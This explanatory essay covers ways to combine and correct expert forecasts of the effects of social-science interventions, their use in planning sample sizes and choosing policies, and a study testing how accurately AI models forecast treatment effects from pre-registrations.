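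If the three people who forecast 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 SD had past MSEs of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.02, their weights would be 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. The weighted average would be 0.114 SD, much closer to the true effect of 0.10 SD than the simple average of 0.15 SD. But if the first person had been lucky in the past and the second unlucky, their MSEs might be swapped. The weighted average would then be 0.20 SD, and its squared error would be four times that of the simple average.

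Bad luck of this kind is likely when records are short. Blanc and Setzer (2020), in *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*, note that the most successful and common way to combine forecasts is to ignore past errors and weight everyone equally. Equal weights miss real differences in skill, but weights calculated from past errors may reflect luck instead, especially when there is little data. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* describes a statistical test of whether forecasters have made enough past judgments for a weighted average to be reliably better. On the SSPP, where results can take years to arrive, many people have no scored forecasts. A sensible compromise is to start everyone at equal weight and adjust the weights only as their records grow.

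Weighting also reduces the benefit of averaging, though enough of it remains when the crowd is large. If a project has 80 forecasters and the eight with the best records receive half of the total weight, the weighted average cancels individual noise about as well as a simple average of 29 people. That number is still within the range recommended in the pilot.

Good evidence from elsewhere shows that choosing the right forecasters can matter more than having many of them. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025) used data from a forecasting competition that ran for several years and found that small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger crowds of less accomplished ones, whether they traded in a prediction market or answered polls in teams. But a competition that long gives its organisers many chances to identify the best forecasters.

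### A test of 516 ways to combine forecasts

*A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers invited teams to submit methods for combining forecasts, and 129 teams sent in 516. They ran all the methods on the same forecasts, which 1,182 people had made about economics, politics, climate and sports, and tracked their accuracy for six months. They had registered the study in advance and reported every method, so they could not pick out the few that happened to work.

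The share of methods that clearly beat the simple mean and median varied by subject, and the gains were largest in politics and climate. The teams were overconfident about their own methods and about other people's. They expected various features to make a method more accurate, but König-Kersting and colleagues found none that consistently did. This contradicts earlier studies in which certain ways of weighting forecasters helped. Those methods may have suited the questions in those studies but might have failed on others.

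The main exception was methods that compared earlier forecasts with what had happened, usually to calculate each person's past error or train a statistical model. These methods were more accurate in politics and climate.

DellaVigna and Vivalt's corrections both use past results, one to estimate how far forecasts are too high and the other to identify accurate forecasters. They therefore belong to the one group of methods that showed an advantage, so the failure of the other features is only weak evidence against them. That failure is stronger evidence against weighting people by their credentials or confidence, which already looked unpromising given DellaVigna and Vivalt's own findings.

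Even so, past outcomes did not bring the same advantage in economics or sports. In those two subjects, a method that had done well earlier was also less likely to keep doing well. Forecasting an economic event differs from forecasting the effect of an intervention, and some SSPP forecasters are persistently accurate, which is a reason to expect past records to be more useful on the SSPP. But the results of the many-designs study make it risky to assume that a weighting scheme will work on new projects because it worked on old ones.

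The evidence is stronger for shrinkage than for weighting. Shrinkage corrects an error that most forecasters share, so it requires estimating only one number from everyone's forecasts, while weighting requires estimating each person's skill separately, often from a handful of results. A fair test would set both corrections using projects that finished before a certain date and apply them to projects that finished later. It would compare the weighted and shrunk forecast with a simple average that had also been shrunk, so that an improvement from shrinkage wasn't attributed to weighting.

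## What are the forecasts good for, and can AI supply them?

Before recruiting anyone, a research team has to guess how large the effect will be, because smaller effects take more people to detect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually count an effect as detected when the result passes a test that would give a false alarm 5 percent of the time if the intervention did nothing, and they usually aim for 80 percent power. For two groups of equal size, the number of people they need is roughly:

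people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (expected effect in SD)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. An expected effect of 0.20 SD requires about 392 people per group, and one of 0.10 SD requires 1,568. Halving the expected effect quadruples the sample because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

Optimistic forecasts therefore lead to studies that are too small. A team that expects tutoring to have an effect of 0.20 SD and recruits 392 pupils per group will have only about a 29 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is really 0.10 SD. The team will probably spend a year tutoring pupils and still be unable to tell whether the tutoring worked. Even a statistically significant benefit would be misleading, because with groups this small it would have to measure at least 0.14 SD, which overstates the true effect by at least 40 percent.

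DellaVigna and Vivalt show how corrected forecasts can give experiments more power. They correct the forecasts by shrinking them and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. In the simplest case, a team whose forecasters expect an effect of 0.20 SD halves it, plans for 0.10 SD and recruits 1,568 people per group.

The corrected forecast is still uncertain, which affects a study's power. If the true effect is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 SD, a forecast of 0.10 SD is right on average. But a study with 1,568 people per group has 29 percent power in the first case and 99 percent in the second, an average of only 64 percent. A careful team would also check its power at the low end of what forecasters expect.

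A team that can't afford more participants can use forecasts to choose fewer programmes to test. With 2,400 people, it could test five programmes against a control group. Each group would have 400 people, and the study would have 56 percent power to detect an effect of 0.15 SD. If it tested only the two programmes with the best forecasts, each group would have 800 people and the power would rise to 85 percent. However, the best programme might be among the three it dropped.

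### Reading the results of a guaranteed-income trial

Forecasts also help people judge a result once it is known. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Excluding the transfers, the $1,000 group's income fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the control group's. Its members were 4.1 percentage points less likely to take part in the labour market and worked one to two hours less per week. They mostly used the extra time for leisure, and the quality of their jobs didn't improve.

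Vivalt and colleagues call the 4.1-point effect on work moderate, but whether it is large depends on what people expected. *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers* (Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, 2023) collected predictions about the trial on the SSPP from September 2023 to the end of March 2024, closing about four months before the employment results came out. Every respondent was eligible for a payment based on the squared error of their forecasts.

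Such a record can change how people interpret a result. If forecasters had, on average, expected participation to fall by 2 points, the trial's 4.1-point drop would show that they had underestimated how much people cut back. If they had expected a fall of 8 points, the same result would be evidence against a common fear about guaranteed income.

The team repeated the exercise for another trial in *Unconditional cash transfers in Chicago and Cook County* (Abdul-Razzak, Bartik and colleagues, 2024). They began collecting forecasts in September 2024, two months after the first trial's employment results appeared, so forecasters could have read those results. Comparing the two sets of forecasts might show how much the first trial changed people's expectations, although the programmes and the forecasters differ.

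Forecasters on the platform usually overestimate effects. Across a large collection of studies, Evans and colleagues found that results differed clearly from the average forecast more often than from zero. Some of these surprises may be real discoveries, while others may just reflect the usual overestimation. A team that wants to show its finding is new should therefore compare it with both the original forecast and one shrunk to correct for overestimation.

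### Choosing between two policies

Officials choosing between two programmes need forecasters to rank them correctly. Otis tested this in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, using more than 9,000 predictions from 863 experts, mostly economics faculty and PhD students. The experts forecast the results of seven large randomised experiments, which gave Otis 161 pairs of policies to compare.

One experiment in Sweden tested ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination. A payment of about $24 raised vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, while information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7 points, which was not clearly different from zero. Only 55 percent of the 52 experts who forecast the results correctly ranked the payment above the information. Otis then drew thousands of random groups from the same experts and averaged each group's forecasts. Groups of ten ranked the two policies correctly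 95 percent of the time, and groups of 30 nearly always did.

Averaging can help this much because it uses the size of each forecast as well as its direction. Suppose the payment does better than information. If five experts predicted that the payment would win by 6 points and another five predicted that information would win by 1 point, only half of them were right, but their average forecast correctly put the payment ahead by 2.5 points.

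Across all seven experiments, individual experts picked the better policy 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Groups of ten were right 82 percent of the time and groups of 30 were right 86 percent of the time. When Otis looked only at pairs whose measured effects were clearly different, where a wrong choice matters most, the groups of 30 were right 92 percent of the time.

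The 161 pairs provide less evidence than 161 independent pairs would, because many of them share a policy. If experts badly underestimate one policy, they may misrank every pair that includes it. Otis didn't adjust for this overlap. The experts' accuracy also varied between experiments. Individual experts did little better than chance at ranking short messages to encourage mask wearing in the United States, but they did quite well at comparing cash with psychotherapy in rural Kenya.

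The broader evidence is less encouraging. Evans and colleagues collected 104 papers containing forecasts and tried six ways of using the forecasts to choose between policies, such as comparing the averages, the medians or the share of forecasters who preferred each policy. Only some of these methods beat random guessing. Otis had chosen experiments with precise results, so the difference may be because the larger collection contains more pairs of policies whose true order is unclear.

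Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether a policy is worth its cost. The Swedish payment worked better than information, but a government would also have to pay people who were going to get vaccinated anyway.

### Giving the task to AI models

A survey on the Social Science Prediction Platform typically gets about 50 responses, according to the platform. A team with a dozen ideas, each in several versions, can't expect 50 people to forecast the results of them all, but an AI model could do it. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, dated 20 November 2026, Vivalt tested how accurately six models from OpenAI and Anthropic forecast results.

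She started from pre-registrations, in which researchers publicly describe a study's design and planned analysis before they know the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 drafted forecasting questions from these documents, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the drafts for duplicates, gaps and unclear wording. Neither model received the papers with the results. One question was how many percentage points a set of pricing schemes would add to the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something.

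This produced 14,103 questions about 39 papers, but most had no matching number in the finished paper. Vivalt paired 5,307 questions with a reported result. She then dropped the questions she couldn't convert to standard deviations and those where the result answered a noticeably different question, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

To test the models on results they couldn't have learned in training, Vivalt used only papers whose results first became public after each model's knowledge cutoff, as reported by its developer. Astra's cutoff was 30 April 2026, so its test had 862 questions from 21 papers whose results became public from May onwards. The models received the study descriptions and the questions but had no internet access.

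For comparison, Vivalt calculated how well someone would do by predicting, for every question in a paper, the average effect in the other papers:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Average effect in other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error (SD) | 0.053 | 0.082 |
| Mean absolute error (SD) | 0.098 | 0.122 |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | 0.021 | 0.035 |

Always predicting zero gave an MSE of 0.040, so Astra did much better than a forecaster who knows only that effects tend to be small. Astra's mean error is nearly twice its median error because it missed badly on a few papers.

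AI forecasts with an error of 0.053 SD would still leave a team with a difficult decision about sample size, because many of the effects are also small. If a team plans for an effect of 0.10 SD and the true effect is 0.047 SD, it needs more than four times as many people as it recruited.

The 862 questions also amount to far fewer than 862 separate tests. A study of newspaper subscriptions in Brazil supplied 319 of them, and a study of nursing-home admissions supplied 275. Vivalt averaged the errors within each paper before averaging across papers, so these two studies couldn't dominate the main MSE, but the evidence about Astra still comes from only 21 papers.

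Some of the measured error came from chance in the studies' own results. For 538 questions, Vivalt could correct for this by subtracting the square of each result's standard error, which measures how far the result is likely to be from the truth by chance. The correction lowered Astra's MSE on those questions from 0.024 to 0.015, a drop of nearly 40 percent.

### Forecasts that come with a range

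Each model also gave a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, between 75 and 83 percent of results fell within the range. The oldest model, GPT-5.1, gave ranges that were too narrow and contained only 65 percent of results. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so the width of the range helped indicate which of a model's forecasts to trust.

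On the SSPP, a comparison across different people found that the more confident ones were less accurate. Vivalt instead compared the same model's answers to different questions, which is more like checking whether one person is more accurate when they feel surer.

A range can also change which programme looks most worth testing. One programme might have a forecast of 0.10 SD and an upper limit of 0.15 SD, while another has a forecast of 0.08 SD and an upper limit of 0.40 SD. An official who must fund one now would choose the first, but a researcher looking for a large success might test the second. When Vivalt selected the top tenth of questions by their upper limits instead of their average forecasts, between 21 and 40 percent of the selection changed, depending on the model. Some of those upper limits may be high only because the studies were small and their results noisy, since the ranges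 had to cover chance as well as uncertainty about the true effect.

### Are the models better than past studies?

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies of the same intervention and outcome, is a more demanding comparison. Vivalt used her older collection of results from 635 impact evaluations of development programmes. For each of 47 combinations of intervention and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, she left out one paper at a time and predicted its result from the others. The MSE of these predictions was 0.095, more than four times Astra's.

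But the older studies had larger effects, which allow larger errors. When Vivalt rescaled them to match the effect sizes in Astra's sample, the MSE of the meta-analyses fell to 0.035. Astra's 0.021 is still lower, but with so few papers, a gap this large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.116). The evidence is stronger for the 32 papers released from February onwards, which were too early to be used to test Astra. On those papers, four of the five eligible models were clearly more accurate than the rescaled meta-analyses.

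Researchers could improve on a simple meta-analysis by accounting for differences between studies, such as where they took place. To match Astra after the rescaling, they would have to explain at least 40 percent of the variation in true effects that the meta-analysis leaves unexplained. In Vivalt's older data, the single most useful characteristic typically explained about 10 percent.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

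Researchers often describe their results in seminar abstracts, on slides or to journalists before the paper is public, and these descriptions could enter a model's training data. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded any paper for which she found a possible one. She also told the models to report any result they remembered. They did so for some of the excluded papers but for none of the 39 she kept.

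A model might fail to report a result that it had learned, so Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best. Even after she removed 10 of the 21 papers from May onwards, every model still beat the average effect in the remaining papers, so leaked results in a few papers are unlikely to explain the main finding.

Some pre-registrations contained helpful numbers. The nursing-home plan, for example, reported a pilot in which responses to applicants of different races differed by 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes. Using a pilot is fair, since a human forecaster would do the same, but it makes the task easier. Excluding the three papers with pilot findings from Astra's sample raised Astra's MSE only slightly, to 0.023, and raised the comparison forecast's to 0.038.

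The choice of studies is a more serious limit. Vivalt favoured studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to make smaller errors when the plans were longer. She sees this as good news because researchers could get better forecasts by describing their studies more fully, though she accepts that studies with long plans may differ in other ways. That is reasonable advice for researchers, but it doesn't show that a model would be equally accurate for an official who has only a paragraph about a new programme.

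Only about a tenth of the original questions were in the final sample, and papers may be more likely to report outcomes that turned out well. Vivalt notes that nearly all the studies were randomised, which may limit selective reporting.

Matching questions to results can also introduce errors. A plan might mention school attendance without giving a period, while the paper reports attendance over two years. Vivalt had the matches reviewed without access to the forecasts, so the review couldn't favour pairs that made the models look good. Any remaining loose matches probably make the models look less accurate than they are, because each compares a forecast with the answer to a slightly different question.

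### What is left for research to find out?

The paper doesn't show that AI beats human forecasters at this task, because no humans were asked the same questions. Comparing Astra's errors with the errors in SSPP forecasts wouldn't show this either, because the studies were different. Vivalt points out that AI has done better than humans at other kinds of forecasting, such as predicting geopolitical events. She also argues that where no trial exists, an AI forecast only has to be better than the human guess officials would otherwise use.

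When officials use AI forecasts to make policy, it may be unclear who is responsible for a bad decision. At a June 2026 panel, the former homeland security official Juliette Kayyem wanted predictions to inform officials up to the point of decision, with a person still responsible for what happened next (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). A forecast with a range suits that role better than a single number because it shows the official how much is still uncertain.

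Vivalt ends her introduction by asking what economists gain from studies that only slightly change people's beliefs if AI can already forecast results this well, and whether they shouldn't try more ambitious projects.

Her figures show that there is still plenty to learn from trials. On the questions where she could remove chance variation, always predicting zero gave a mean squared error of 0.038 and Astra's forecasts gave 0.015, so nearly two-fifths of the error remained. She suggests concentrating research where AI forecasts are most uncertain and where an answer could change a decision. For example, if a programme is worth funding at any effect above 0.05 SD, a trial is unlikely to change the decision when the forecast range is 0.08 to 0.12 SD, but could easily change it when the range is -0.10 to 0.30 SD.
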